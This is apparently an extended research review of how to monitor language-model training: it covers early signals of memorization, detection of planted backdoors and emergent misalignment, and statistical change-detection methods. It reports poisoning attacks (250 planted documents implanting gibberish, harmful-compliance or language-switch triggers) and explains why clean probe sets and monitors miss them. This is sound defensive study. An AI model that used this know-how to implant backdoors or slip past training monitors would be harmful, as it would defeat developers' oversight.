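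### How early the loss separates

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal in six Pythia models, focusing on the one with a billion parameters. For each model they chose 32 recited passages, 32 recollected passages and 64 controls that the finished model could not recite. Half of the controls had more than five copies in the training data. They left out code and simple templates.

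The average loss on recited passages separated from that on controls by step 256 of 143,000, and the loss on recollected passages by step 1,000. By step 10,000, the model ranked the right token first at more than 80% of positions in the memorized passages, almost twice the share for controls. The 32-token test does not show most of this progress. A model with an independent 80% chance of getting each token right would get all 32 right on only about one passage in 1,300.

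However, the early separation probably has little to do with memory of these particular passages. A recollected passage occurs at most five times, and if its copies fall at random points in the run, the chance that even one has appeared by step 1,000 is only a few per cent. These passages must mostly be easier to predict for other reasons, such as plainer wording or similar texts elsewhere in the data. This could still help a forecast, but a small model or a simple statistic of the text might provide the same information without any monitoring.

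### Splitting up each change in loss

Eichin and colleagues also wanted to know why some passages need many copies and others don't. Each training step changes the weights a little, and the change has several sources: the passage itself, if it is in the current batch, the other texts in the batch, and weight decay (a standard rule that shrinks all the weights slightly). For each source,

change in the passage's loss = −(sensitivity) × (update size) × (alignment)

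Sensitivity is how much the passage's loss changes when the weights move. Update size is how far this source moves them. Alignment is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely the movement follows the direction that would most reduce the passage's loss.

Suppose the sensitivity is 2. A copy of the passage moves the weights by 0.05 with an alignment of 0.3, which lowers the loss on the passage by 0.03. The other texts move them by 0.2 with an alignment of −0.05, which raises it by 0.02. The step therefore lowers the loss by 0.01 overall. If later steps contain no copy and the other texts keep moving the weights in the same way, they will reverse this drop almost at once.

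Recited passages aligned strongly with their own updates, at 0.3 to 0.4, compared with about 0.25 for recollected passages and 0.18 for controls. But from step 256 onwards, updates from other data worked against recited passages, increasingly so as training went on. Recollected passages had close to zero alignment with other data, so the rest of training had little effect on them. This would explain why a few copies are enough for some passages while others need constant repetition. The opposing effect of other data was weaker in larger models, which fits the finding of Tirumala and colleagues that larger models forget less.

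These are estimates for simulated updates. The published checkpoints lack some of the optimizer's internal records, so Eichin and colleagues left out momentum (the part of each update carried over from earlier steps) and estimated another term from fresh data.

They then trained a simple linear classifier to tell memorized passages from controls, using measurements from one checkpoint at a time:

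| Model and step | Loss alone | Loss and gradient features |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, step 10,000 | 84.4% | 90.6% |
| Pythia-6.9B, step 10,000 | 77.3% | 88.3% |

Step 10,000 is 7% of the way through training. For the 1B model, accuracy using both loss and gradient features peaked at 96.1% at step 40,000. Loss alone is less informative in the larger model because that model also predicts the controls well. The gradient features make up for much of this.

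There were only 128 passages, so the improvement from 84.4% to 90.6% amounts to eight passages, and the improvement for the 6.9B model amounts to fourteen. The second is more convincing, but neither is large enough to establish how much the gradient features add. The labels are also noisy. When Eichin and colleagues repeated the 32-token test, 10–20% of the passages labelled as memorized failed it, probably because small numerical differences between computers had changed a token.

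The choice of controls raises a further doubt, because they came from the end of the training data. Most of the checkpoints had not reached that part, whereas many of the memorized passages appeared earlier. By step 40,000, the classifier might partly be detecting whether the model had already trained on a passage. This applies less to the duplicated controls, which had copies elsewhere in the data. Accuracy was already 67–69% during the first 256 steps, when the model had learned very little, which suggests that the two groups of text differed from the start. A better test would take controls from the same part of the data as the memorized passages and match the two groups for how predictable they are to a model that has never trained on them.

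### Most flags would be wrong

Half of the 128 passages were memorized, so a coin flip would have been right half the time. In a real corpus, memorized passages are much rarer. Suppose a developer checks 10,000 passages, of which the finished model will memorize 1%, and the classifier is 96% accurate on both kinds:

- Of the 100 passages that will be memorized, it flags 96.
- Of the 9,900 others, it wrongly flags 4%, or 396.

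Only 96 of the 492 flags are right, about one in five. At the accuracies for Pythia-1B at step 10,000, about one in eleven flags would be right with the gradient features and about one in nineteen with loss alone.

Prashanth and colleagues had a similar problem when they predicted memorization on a random sample of the training data. Their predictor worked better when it treated the three types of passage separately. But its precision was still low for rarely repeated passages, where privacy is the main concern, even though it could use the finished model's perplexity.

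How much the false flags matter depends on what the developer does next. One flag would not justify abandoning a run, but a developer could easily retest 492 passages at later checkpoints and remove any copies that the model has yet to train on. However, Borkar's experiments showed that deleting data can make a model memorize more of what remains. At the same error rate, checking all 146 million sequences in Pythia's training run would produce nearly 6 million false flags. The gradient features also take too much compute to calculate for a whole corpus, as Eichin and colleagues acknowledge (see "What monitoring would cost at frontier scale").

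A developer can make the flags more reliable by first selecting passages that are likely to be memorized, such as those with many copies in the training data. If 20% of the selected passages will be memorized, then at the same 96% accuracy, six in seven flagged passages will be memorized. The method therefore looks more useful for checking a watch list of sensitive texts than for searching an entire corpus.

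### Low loss without recitation

Some researchers use "memorized" in a much looser sense. Li, Fan and Zhou (*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, 2025) studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters that sends each token through only some of its components, called experts. They counted a training sample as memorized once the model's loss on it became low and stayed close to its final value. Li and colleagues accept that, by this definition, a model can "memorize" text it has never trained on. They don't test whether the model can recite the samples they count as memorized.

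Li and colleagues found that different samples reached this point at different times, and that benchmark scores began to improve steadily only later. Maths and code required more memorized samples than common-sense questions did. Meanwhile, different samples' routes through the experts became more similar, even for samples whose loss had stopped falling. They propose tracking these routes as a substitute for benchmark tests that takes almost no extra work.

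The study is evidence that a model can keep changing internally while the training loss is flat. It provides little evidence about recitation, and the delay is hard to interpret. The most striking graphs group benchmark questions by when the model began to answer them consistently correctly, so each group's score was bound to jump at about that time. The study's definition of "memorized" also compares each checkpoint with the final one, which a developer can't do during the run.

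### Experiments with inserted text

When researchers compare passages that a model happened to memorize with others, they can't easily separate the effect of training on a passage from the effect of its wording. Wei and colleagues avoided this by inserting text into the training data themselves. They randomly assigned book passages, biographies and test questions to appear between 0 and 256 times, and trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Any consistent difference between passages with no copies and passages with four must then come from the copies. (The insertions imitated accidental exposure; text planted to change a model's behaviour is a different problem, covered in "Whether implanted behaviours leave a trace in training".)

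The results support using loss as the more sensitive measure. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to detectably lower the loss on it, but the recitation test showed a difference only at 16 copies. The same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus, so a threshold such as "more than five copies" can't be reused unchanged in another training run.

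Some of the harms don't require the model to recite text. A single copy of a test question was enough to raise accuracy on three of the benchmarks. When Wei and colleagues trained models on many paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies, the models could still supply the personal details. At high numbers of copies, the larger model trained on paraphrases did so more accurately from a name alone than the model trained on exact copies. The 32-token test could miss this kind of leak, so a developer would do better to prompt the checkpoint directly for the person's details.

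They also varied when the text appeared. If they inserted it only during the first quarter of training, the model had forgotten it by the end. Text inserted only in the last quarter was easier to extract than text spread over the whole run. By contrast, *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced the Pythia models, found that a passage's position in training made no difference. In their 2026 position paper, Biderman and colleagues report that later studies with better methods also found that models memorize late data more readily. They also cite evidence that models absorb text most readily 10–20% of the way through training, so recency isn't the only factor. They still regard predicting which individual sequences a model will memorize as an open problem.

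*Pythia* nevertheless recommended putting worrying text at the beginning, so that a developer could test for it before the run ended. The later results give a second reason, since the model may forget the text. They also complicate the test, because a model that can recite a passage a quarter of the way through the run may no longer be able to at the end. In the forecasts for Pythia-12B, more than 90% of the sequences that an early checkpoint could recite were still memorized at the end, probably because most had further copies later in the data. A developer can count those copies in advance, and should take an early recitation much more seriously when more copies are still to come.

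## Whether implanted behaviours leave a trace in training

A developer who tests for memorization has the passage and its correct continuation, but someone else chose a backdoor's trigger and response and wants to keep them secret. The developer could look for traces of the backdoor in the loss on the planted documents as the model trains on them, in the loss on a clean probe set, or in the model's weights and internal activity.

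### Why a clean probe set may show nothing

Suppose a share q of the tokens in a probe set come after the trigger. As the model learns the backdoor, the average loss on the probe set changes by

q × (change after the trigger) + (1 − q) × (change everywhere else)

The attacker tries to keep the model's behaviour almost unchanged on inputs without the trigger, and the developer's monitoring set contains the trigger only if the developer happened to include it. Without the trigger, tracking individual tokens doesn't help, because the backdoor affects none of the tokens in the set. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) describes the same problem for classifiers, which can have a low error on both the poisoned training data and clean test data. Guessing the trigger is rarely practical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion possible three-token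 triggers.

The planted documents can also be a tiny part of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data had 100, 250 or 500 planted documents scattered through it, meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

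Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. If the loss on every one of these tokens fell by 10 nats, the average over all the training data would fall by

0.0000016 × 10 = 0.000016

That is about six hours of ordinary progress at the rate of 0.022 nats a year used for comparison in the first section. The effect also shrinks as models grow, because larger models train on more clean data but the attacker needs no more planted documents. In the largest run, a planted document appeared about once in every billion tokens.

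Even testing a model with a string that resembles the trigger may not reveal an implanted behaviour. Souly and colleagues also continued training Pythia-6.9B from its halfway point, on data that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The models they checked kept writing in English when the text contained a similar-looking string instead of the trigger.

Some triggers are broader than the attacker intended, so a varied probe set is more likely to activate them. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned about 800 models with backdoors, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. One 8-billion-parameter model learned to comply with harmful requests that contained phrases referring to Joe Biden. It also complied up to 97% of the time when the request named Donald Trump or Barack Obama. Another type of backdoor made models write negatively about a particular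 famous person whenever that person came up. Ordinary text about public figures could activate either type of backdoor, so a probe set should include plenty of it.

### Loss on the planted documents

In older work on image classifiers, researchers could often identify poisoned examples by how quickly the model learned them. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, with nine different attacks. In every case, the loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones, because a trigger that always comes with the same label is much easier to learn than the appearance of a real object. For six of the attacks, the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data.

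Discarding the images with the lowest loss didn't work. Some poisoned images kept a high loss, and some attacks needed only 50 or 100 images, so missing a few could let the attack succeed. Later in training, many clean images had a low loss too. Li and colleagues therefore widened the gap between the losses on poisoned and clean images. Whenever the loss on an image fell below 0.5, training pushed it back up, and mainly the images the model learned fastest stayed below that level. They set aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss and trained the model to unlearn the link between trigger and label. The resulting models were almost as accurate as models trained on clean data, and the attacks succeeded about as often as expected by chance.

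Later work also followed each example. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) describes a defence that records each training example's loss over several passes and uses some examples known to be clean to give each training example an anomaly score.

This approach would be hard to use in language model pretraining. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) found that the share of poisoned data is one of the main factors in whether a backdoor succeeds, and Li and colleagues saw the loss on poisoned images fall faster when there were more of them. Their poisoned share of 10% is about 60,000 times the share in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model. Pretraining also goes through most of its data roughly once, so a developer would see the loss on each planted document only once. The developer would have to spot a trend across 250 documents, a billion tokens apart,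 without knowing that they belonged together.

Planted documents also don't necessarily end up with a low loss. The gibberish in the 2025 study consisted of tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 200,000. If the model uses the same vocabulary, the best it can do is to give every token the same probability, which gives a loss of ln 200,000, or about 12.2 nats per token. A filter that removed text with unusually low loss would keep these documents. A developer could search for a rare string that is repeatedly followed by a sudden rise in loss. That might work for gibberish, but probably not for a backdoor whose planted text reads like ordinary prose.

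### Checking each training step

In *Pots*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) proposed a different check, called Proof-of-Training-Steps. A trainer reports the data used for one training step, and an auditor repeats the step from the same starting weights. To save time, the auditor updates only the last layer or last few layers, then measures the distance between the resulting weights and the trainer's. If the distance exceeds the normal variation between honest repetitions, the auditor rejects the step.

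The method was tested by fine-tuning four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. In three of them, checking only the last layer detected undeclared poisoned data when it made up about 10% of a batch. In Llama-3.2-1B, the poisoned data had to make up about 50% of a batch, though checking a few more layers improved detection. The check was sometimes three times as fast as the training step.

At 10%, some of the attacks already worked. With the trigger present, Llama-3.2-1B refused harmless requests 56% of the time, compared with 16% for the smallest model. But a pretraining batch is much larger. If it held 4 million tokens, one planted document of 1,680 tokens would make up 0.04% of it, far below any proportion Seddik and colleagues tested.

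This method can catch a dishonest employee who trains on something other than the declared data, but not an outsider who has put poisoned pages on the web, because the auditor would repeat the training step with the same poisoned pages and get the same weights. The trainer and auditor also need identical hardware, and the method's developers have not tested it in pretraining or reinforcement learning.

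Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, criticize the method for treating early poisoning as normal and missing backdoors added after initial training. They say it periodically fine-tunes checkpoints on clean data and looks for drift in the weights, but the published protocol is different. The first criticism is partly right, since an auditor who starts from poisoned weights will treat them as normal. The second seems inconsistent with the experiments, all of which added the backdoor during fine-tuning.

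### Side effects on ordinary tasks

A backdoor might also slightly change how the model behaves on text without the trigger. Hughes and colleagues compared each backdoored model with one fine-tuned on the same clean data. Average accuracy on four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of the clean model's, but accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, changed by up to 10%. It fell in models trained to comply with harmful requests and rose in those trained to write negatively.

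This is some evidence that a clean probe set can detect a backdoor without containing the trigger. But poisoned examples made up 10% of the fine-tuning data for most of these models. During a real run, a developer also wouldn't have a matched clean model and could only compare a checkpoint with earlier ones, and a benchmark score can change by a few points for many harmless reasons.

An attacker who controls the training process, not just some of the data, can also try to suppress side effects. When Hughes and colleagues penalized changes on clean text, negative-sentiment backdoors often still worked in models with up to 7 billion parameters. Most backdoors for harmful requests failed, and the 8-billion-parameter models lost much of their general ability.

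Any alarm threshold would also depend on how the attacker planted the backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo et al., 2024) tested detectors that inspect finished models. They did well on standard benchmarks but much worse when the attacker had trained on the poisoned data more or less intensively than usual.

### Misalignment without a trigger

Some harmful training data changes a model's behaviour on all kinds of questions, so developers can test for the change without having to guess a trigger. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues then reported that it appeared suddenly, when the direction of the weight updates changed sharply. If that were generally true, developers could watch for this change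 in direction during training.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, could not confirm this. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model became broadly misaligned, but a sharp turn around step 200 of the first phase did not coincide with the change in behaviour, and the pattern did not recur in later phases. The size of the training updates gave no consistent warning either. This is a fairly weak negative result, because they used one model and mainly one dataset, and they appear to compare the turn in one training setup with misalignment scores from another.

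Rao and colleagues also found a reason to be cautious about fast transitions. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed enough to reverse the misalignment, and further risky advice no longer brought it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after matching the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

Other evidence points to a more gradual change. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that in most cases misalignment increased logarithmically as the loss on the narrow training data fell. Misalignment could still rise suddenly during training, because the loss dropped quickly in some runs. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested checkpoints every five steps in runs of 40 steps. On average, models had done 93% of their learning of the intended task before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven cases where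 it appeared, stopping early avoided it entirely while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. This required only frequent behavioural tests, with no measurement of the model's internals.

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built the most thoroughly tested monitor of this kind. They found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. At each checkpoint they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the model's average activity had moved along each direction. A statistical model, fitted to runs on four datasets, then predicted the share of misaligned answers. They tested it on 468 checkpoints from three other datasets, and counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned.

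| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Overall size of the internal shift | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| One "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |

The poor result for training loss is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding. Within a run on harmful data, a lower loss means the model has learned more of the harm. But loss also falls when a model learns harmless mathematics, so loss alone can't show whether a model is learning something harmful.

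Of 24 runs that became dangerous, the trait monitor raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. Checkpoints were ten steps apart, so the monitor detected the behaviour promptly but gave hardly any advance warning. The monitor also has to be fitted on training similar to the run it watches. When Nghiem and colleagues applied monitors fitted on small adapters to runs that updated all the weights, the monitors missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. The team did not test hidden backdoors. A backdoor without side effects would presumably leave the measured activity unchanged, because the prompts are neutral.

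*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests that a model's internal features might give an earlier signal than tests of its answers. A feature associated with a misaligned persona became active when 5% of the training data was incorrect, although tests still found no misalignment. Misaligned answers began to appear at a share somewhere between 25% and 75%. However, these results compare models trained on different mixtures, so they don't show that the feature becomes active before misaligned answers appear within a single training run.

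### Data that passes a safety screen

Two findings from late 2026 show the limits of removing harmful data before training. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al.) found that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al.) found that clean, contrasting data can make poisoned data more effective. A document's effect therefore depends partly on the rest of the training data, which a screen that judges documents one at a time can't take into account. Both findings are reasons to examine the model as well as the data, although neither shows that a training monitor would have caught the problem.

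Experiments with harmless preferences suggest one way to look for traces of implanted behaviours. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave a small "teacher" model a preference for a particular animal and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any explicit references to the animal, then trained a "student" model on the numbers. The student often acquired the preference, sometimes even when its architecture differed from the teacher's. The effect was much stronger when the teacher and student started as copies of the same model.

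Nobody could have found the preference by reading the numbers. But Tang and colleagues measured it as the probability of the animal's name after prompts about preferences, which is equivalent to a token loss. A probe set with many ordinary questions about likes, opinions and loyalties could therefore reveal such a change even if nobody knew its source. It would miss a preference that appeared only after a trigger.

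### An experiment on susceptibilities

There seems to be no published test of whether susceptibilities, which link the loss on a token to one component of the model, can reveal a planted behaviour. The closest work is a measurement by Hughes and colleagues of how strongly a finished model's tendency to refuse depends on both its input and its weights. This dependence usually dropped sharply when they added the planted trigger and less when they added other strings that also got harmful answers. But they had put the real trigger on the list of candidates, so they showed that one can recognise a trigger, not that one can find it. (Rachapudi and colleagues also write of "susceptibility", but they mean that a model with one backdoor learns a second more easily.)

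There are reasons to expect a weak signal. If the weights that carry the backdoor had no effect on clean text, changing them would not change the loss on any token of that text, so the susceptibilities of those tokens would contain no trace of the backdoor. Including the planted documents would hardly help an LLC estimate either. Suppose that SGLD runs with nβ = 1,000 and that losing the backdoor adds 10 nats to the loss on 0.00016% of tokens. A setting of the weights without the backdoor would still be exp(−1,000 × 0.000016), or 98%, as probable as one with it, so the backdoor would have little effect on which weights are sampled.

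Real models reuse components for many purposes, and the changes on TruthfulQA suggest that backdoors affect ordinary text. Researchers could measure how much by continuing to train two copies of a small Pythia model. One copy would train on planted documents, and the other on the same documents with ordinary text after the trigger, so that the rare trigger string alone could not explain any difference. The experiment would need several random seeds, closely spaced checkpoints and different numbers of planted documents, including too few for the backdoor to work.

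Analysts who did not know which runs contained the backdoor would then try to identify them from token losses on a clean probe set, and separately from susceptibilities on the same text, at the same false-alarm rate. They would repeat the test with the trigger included to see whether a failure came from the measurement or from the missing trigger. If they could identify the backdoored runs on clean text using susceptibilities but not losses, developers could use susceptibilities to detect backdoors that they have no other obvious way to find.

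## Detecting a transition while training is still running

Someone studying a finished training curve can smooth each measurement using its neighbours on both sides, fit a curve to the plateaus before and after a drop, and pick the transition date that fits best. The plateaus that divide an LLC curve into stages, for instance, are much easier to recognise afterwards. A developer in the middle of a run has only the measurements so far. A low reading at the latest checkpoint could be the start of a transition or just noise, and waiting for more checkpoints makes the answer clearer but delays the alarm. The developer also has to decide again at every checkpoint, which gives hundreds of chances to be wrong.

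Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) traces it to factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. Shewhart's early rule raises an alarm as soon as one measurement falls outside fixed limits. It ignores all earlier measurements, so it can be very slow to detect a small change.

### The cumulative-sum test

Page's cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until they amount to something. To detect a fall in loss, one chooses a baseline, an allowance and a threshold h, and after each measurement xₙ computes

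Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + (baseline − xₙ) − allowance), starting from W₀ = 0

The alarm goes off when the sum Wₙ exceeds the threshold h. The allowance is normally half the drop one wants to detect, so the sum tends to fall back towards zero when there is only ordinary noise.

Suppose the average loss on a group of tokens has been about 3.00, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between checkpoints, and the developer wants to detect a drop of 0.10. The allowance is then 0.05. In this invented series the drop happens at checkpoint 6, and the threshold is 0.15:

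| Checkpoint | Loss | Below baseline | After allowance | Sum W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.02 | −0.02 | −0.07 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.97 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.01 | −0.01 | −0.06 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.93 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 3.03 | −0.03 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 2.93 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 2.86 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.16 (alarm) |

The low reading at checkpoint 4 doesn't matter, because the next reading cancels it. The alarm comes at the third reading after the drop. Shewhart's rule with limits of three standard deviations would have required a reading below 2.85, so it would not have raised an alarm.

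A lower threshold would give an earlier alarm but more false ones. The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length, the expected number of measurements before an alarm when nothing has changed. For independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ and a drop of size δ, the average run length is at least e^b, where b = h·δ/σ² and h is the threshold. Here b is 0.15 × 0.10 / 0.0025 = 6, so the developer can expect at least 400 checkpoints, on average, before a false alarm.

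When false alarms are rare, the average delay is approximately

delay ≈ ln(average run length) / I, where I = δ² / (2σ²)

and no method can do much better. In the example I is 2, which gives 6/2 = 3 measurements. Because of the logarithm, making false alarms a hundred times rarer adds only 2.3 measurements to the delay. Small changes cost far more. If the drop were 0.05 instead of 0.10, I would fall to a quarter of its value and the delay would rise to 12 measurements.

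### Bayesian online change-point detection

CUSUM requires a guess at the size of the drop. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, avoid this by keeping a probability for every possible "run length", the time since the last change. Let H be the chance of a change at any given checkpoint, such as 1 in 100. The algorithm is:

1. Put all the probability on a run length of 0.
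2. When a measurement x arrives, calculate for each run length r how probable x would be, judging only by the last r measurements. Call this π(r).
3. Let each run continue: the new weight of r + 1 is P(r) × π(r) × (1 − H).
4. Allow for a change: the new weight of 0 is H times the sum of P(r) × π(r) over all r.
5. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they add up to 1.
6. Update the estimated mean and spread for each run length, and go back to step 2.

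When H is constant, the probability that the run length is exactly 0 equals H, whatever the data. An alarm therefore has to use the probability that the run is short, for instance under five checkpoints.

Suppose the loss has long been around 3.00, with the same noise as before, and there is a 1% chance that it has just shifted to a new level, which could be anywhere within about half a nat of 3.00. A reading of 2.86 raises that chance to about 5%. If the next reading is 2.88, the chance rises to about 37%. The second reading has a larger effect because it is close to the first, as we would expect if the loss had shifted but not if it were still around 3.00.

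The method has more run lengths to track as data arrive, although it can drop those with negligible probability. Adams and MacKay tried it on measurements from a well, share prices and coal-mining disasters. These series suit the method because they stay at one level for a while and then jump, whereas a training loss rarely stays level.

### A million trajectories

A developer who follows individual tokens runs a great many tests at once. With a million tokens, 1,000 checkpoints and an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per test, the expected number of false alarms is

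1,000,000 × 1,000 × 0.0001 = 100,000

or about 100 at every checkpoint. An event that changed 500 tokens at once would still stand out against that. One that changed 20 would be hard to tell from an unlucky checkpoint.

Grouping related tokens reduces both false alarms and noise. With 1,000 groups of 1,000 tokens, the same error rate produces 100 false alarms in the whole run. If each token's loss varies independently between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, the group average has a standard deviation of only about 0.01. A drop of 0.1 nats in every token of the group is then ten standard deviations in the average, although it would be too small to detect in any single token.

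But the groups have to match the tokens that the event affects. If ten tokens in a group fall by one nat and the rest don't change, the average falls by 0.01, which is about one standard deviation, even though each of the ten has fallen by more than three of its own standard deviations. The groups that *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* found came from a completed run, so a developer monitoring a live run would have to take them from an earlier model or choose them by hand. The noise also isn't fully independent across tokens, because all the losses come from the same weights and a slightly bad checkpoint raises the loss on most tokens.

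Halme and Koivunen compared six methods on 100 simulated streams, keeping the total strength of the change constant. Methods designed for sparse changes detected the change fastest when very few streams changed, and one that pools weak evidence did better as more streams changed. They suggest running both kinds in parallel, which seems sensible when we don't know what kind of change to expect.

Another approach is to control the false-discovery rate, the expected share of flagged tokens that have not really changed. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure calculates, for each of the 1,000,000 tokens, the probability that a change at least as large would occur by chance. It sorts the tokens from lowest to highest probability and flags the first k, where k is the largest number for which the k-th probability is at most k × q / 1,000,000 and q is the tolerated rate. This makes events that affect many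 tokens easier to flag. With q = 10%, the threshold is 1 in 10 million for a token that changes alone, but 1 in 20,000 for each of 500 tokens that change together.

Repeating this at every checkpoint causes a further problem, because any method with a finite average run length will eventually raise a false alarm (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025, *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*). If nothing has changed when the developer stops to investigate the first alarm, every flagged token is a false discovery and the false-discovery rate is 100%, however long the alarm took to come.

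One method limits the error per unit of expected monitoring time. A developer who will accept a false-discovery rate of 10% over 1,000 checkpoints sets the limit at 0.0001 per checkpoint. The method updates an evidence score for each token, similar to the exponential of a CUSUM statistic, and uses a rule like Benjamini–Hochberg to determine which scores are high enough to report a change. The error limit holds even if the tokens are not independent, but each score must remain valid when the decision to stop depends on all the other tokens' scores.

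If only one token changed, its score would have to reach 10 billion, whose logarithm is 23. By the delay formula, with noise of 0.3 nats, this would take about four checkpoints if the token's loss fell by a full nat and about 400 if it fell by 0.1. Correcting for a million streams therefore adds little delay for large drops but makes small ones practically undetectable one token at a time. Dandapanthula and Ramdas also note that it can take less evidence to raise a general alarm than to identify which streams changed, so a developer could raise the alarm during the run and identify the streams by closer testing.

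### Changes that are part of normal training

The formulas assume that the loss stays level until a transition, but it normally drifts downwards during training. Suppose the loss in the CUSUM example had no noise and fell by 0.01 at every checkpoint. The sum would start to grow at checkpoint 6 and pass the threshold at checkpoint 11, although the model was still learning at the same rate. The test should therefore use the difference between the measured loss and a forecast, which might be based on a curve fitted to recent checkpoints or on an earlier run. If the forecast adapts too quickly, the test will miss a slow transition, and if it adapts too slowly, the test will raise false alarms.

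Other changes are sudden and real but harmless. When the developer lowers the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, the loss drops on many tokens at once. Subtracting the average change over the probe set removes much of this drop, but the method works less well when the developer switches the data mixture. If the share of code doubles, the loss on code tokens will fall faster than the rest, much as it would if the model had learned a new programming skill. The developer knows when the switch happens and can restart the baseline, but a real transition soon afterward would then be easy to miss.

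Titsias, Sygnowski and Chen (2020), in *Sequential Changepoint Detection in Neural Networks with Checkpoints*, describe a way to distinguish a change in the data from a change in the model. Their method keeps a copy of the network from some steps earlier and uses it to score all the training data that has arrived since. Because the copy's weights are fixed, a shift in its scores must come from a change in the data. The tests ran online, during training on a sequence of tasks with no signal when the task switched. They detected the switches better than a version of Adams and MacKay's algorithm applied to the same kind of scores.

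To limit false alarms over a long run, Titsias and colleagues divide a fixed total false-alarm probability, δ, between successive tests. Test number i, counting from zero, gets (1 − η) × ηⁱ × δ, where η is 0.99. If δ is 5%, the first test gets 0.05% and the hundred-and-first gets 0.018%. The total never exceeds 5%, but the tests become stricter as the run goes on. For safety monitoring, the method is most useful as a filter. If the frozen copy's scores also shift, the developer has a mundane explanation to rule out first.

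No algorithm can place a change more precisely than the gap between measurements. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how the internal representations of 96 documents change from layer to layer at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. At step 256, almost none of the deep-layer measurements fell in the region typical of trained models, and at step 512 the vast majority did. The transition could have taken anywhere from one step to all 256, or about half a billion tokens of training. A CUSUM test that needed three readings after the change would have had to wait until step 2,000, because the next three checkpoints were at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000.

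A developer can avoid part of this problem by recording losses on the probe set between checkpoints, without saving the weights. This doesn't help with measurements that someone thinks of only after the run.

### Training maps

The methods above look for a departure from a baseline. Another approach is to divide training into recurring phases and identify which one the model is in. *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a hidden Markov model for this, which assumes that a system moves between a few unobserved states. Each state has its own typical measurements and probabilities of leading to the others. The measurements were 14 simple statistics of the weights, such as their average size and variance. For each task, Hu and colleagues trained 40 networks from different random starting points and fitted one hidden Markov model to the resulting sequences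 of measurements, holding out a fifth of the runs to choose the number of states.

The result is a map of the routes that training can take. On modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113), some networks went directly from the first state to the low-loss state, while others passed through one or two extra states and took thousands of epochs longer. Hu and colleagues use the term "detour" for an optional state associated with slow learning. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images, all 40 runs followed the same route.

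Hu and colleagues fitted the map to finished runs, so they did not detect any transitions during training. They also scaled each statistic by its average over as many as 1,000 checkpoints, which a developer would not have early in a run. They state that their regression relates states to learning time but does not forecast it. A developer could fit the map to earlier runs, hold the scaling constant, and then calculate the most likely current state of a new run as measurements arrive.

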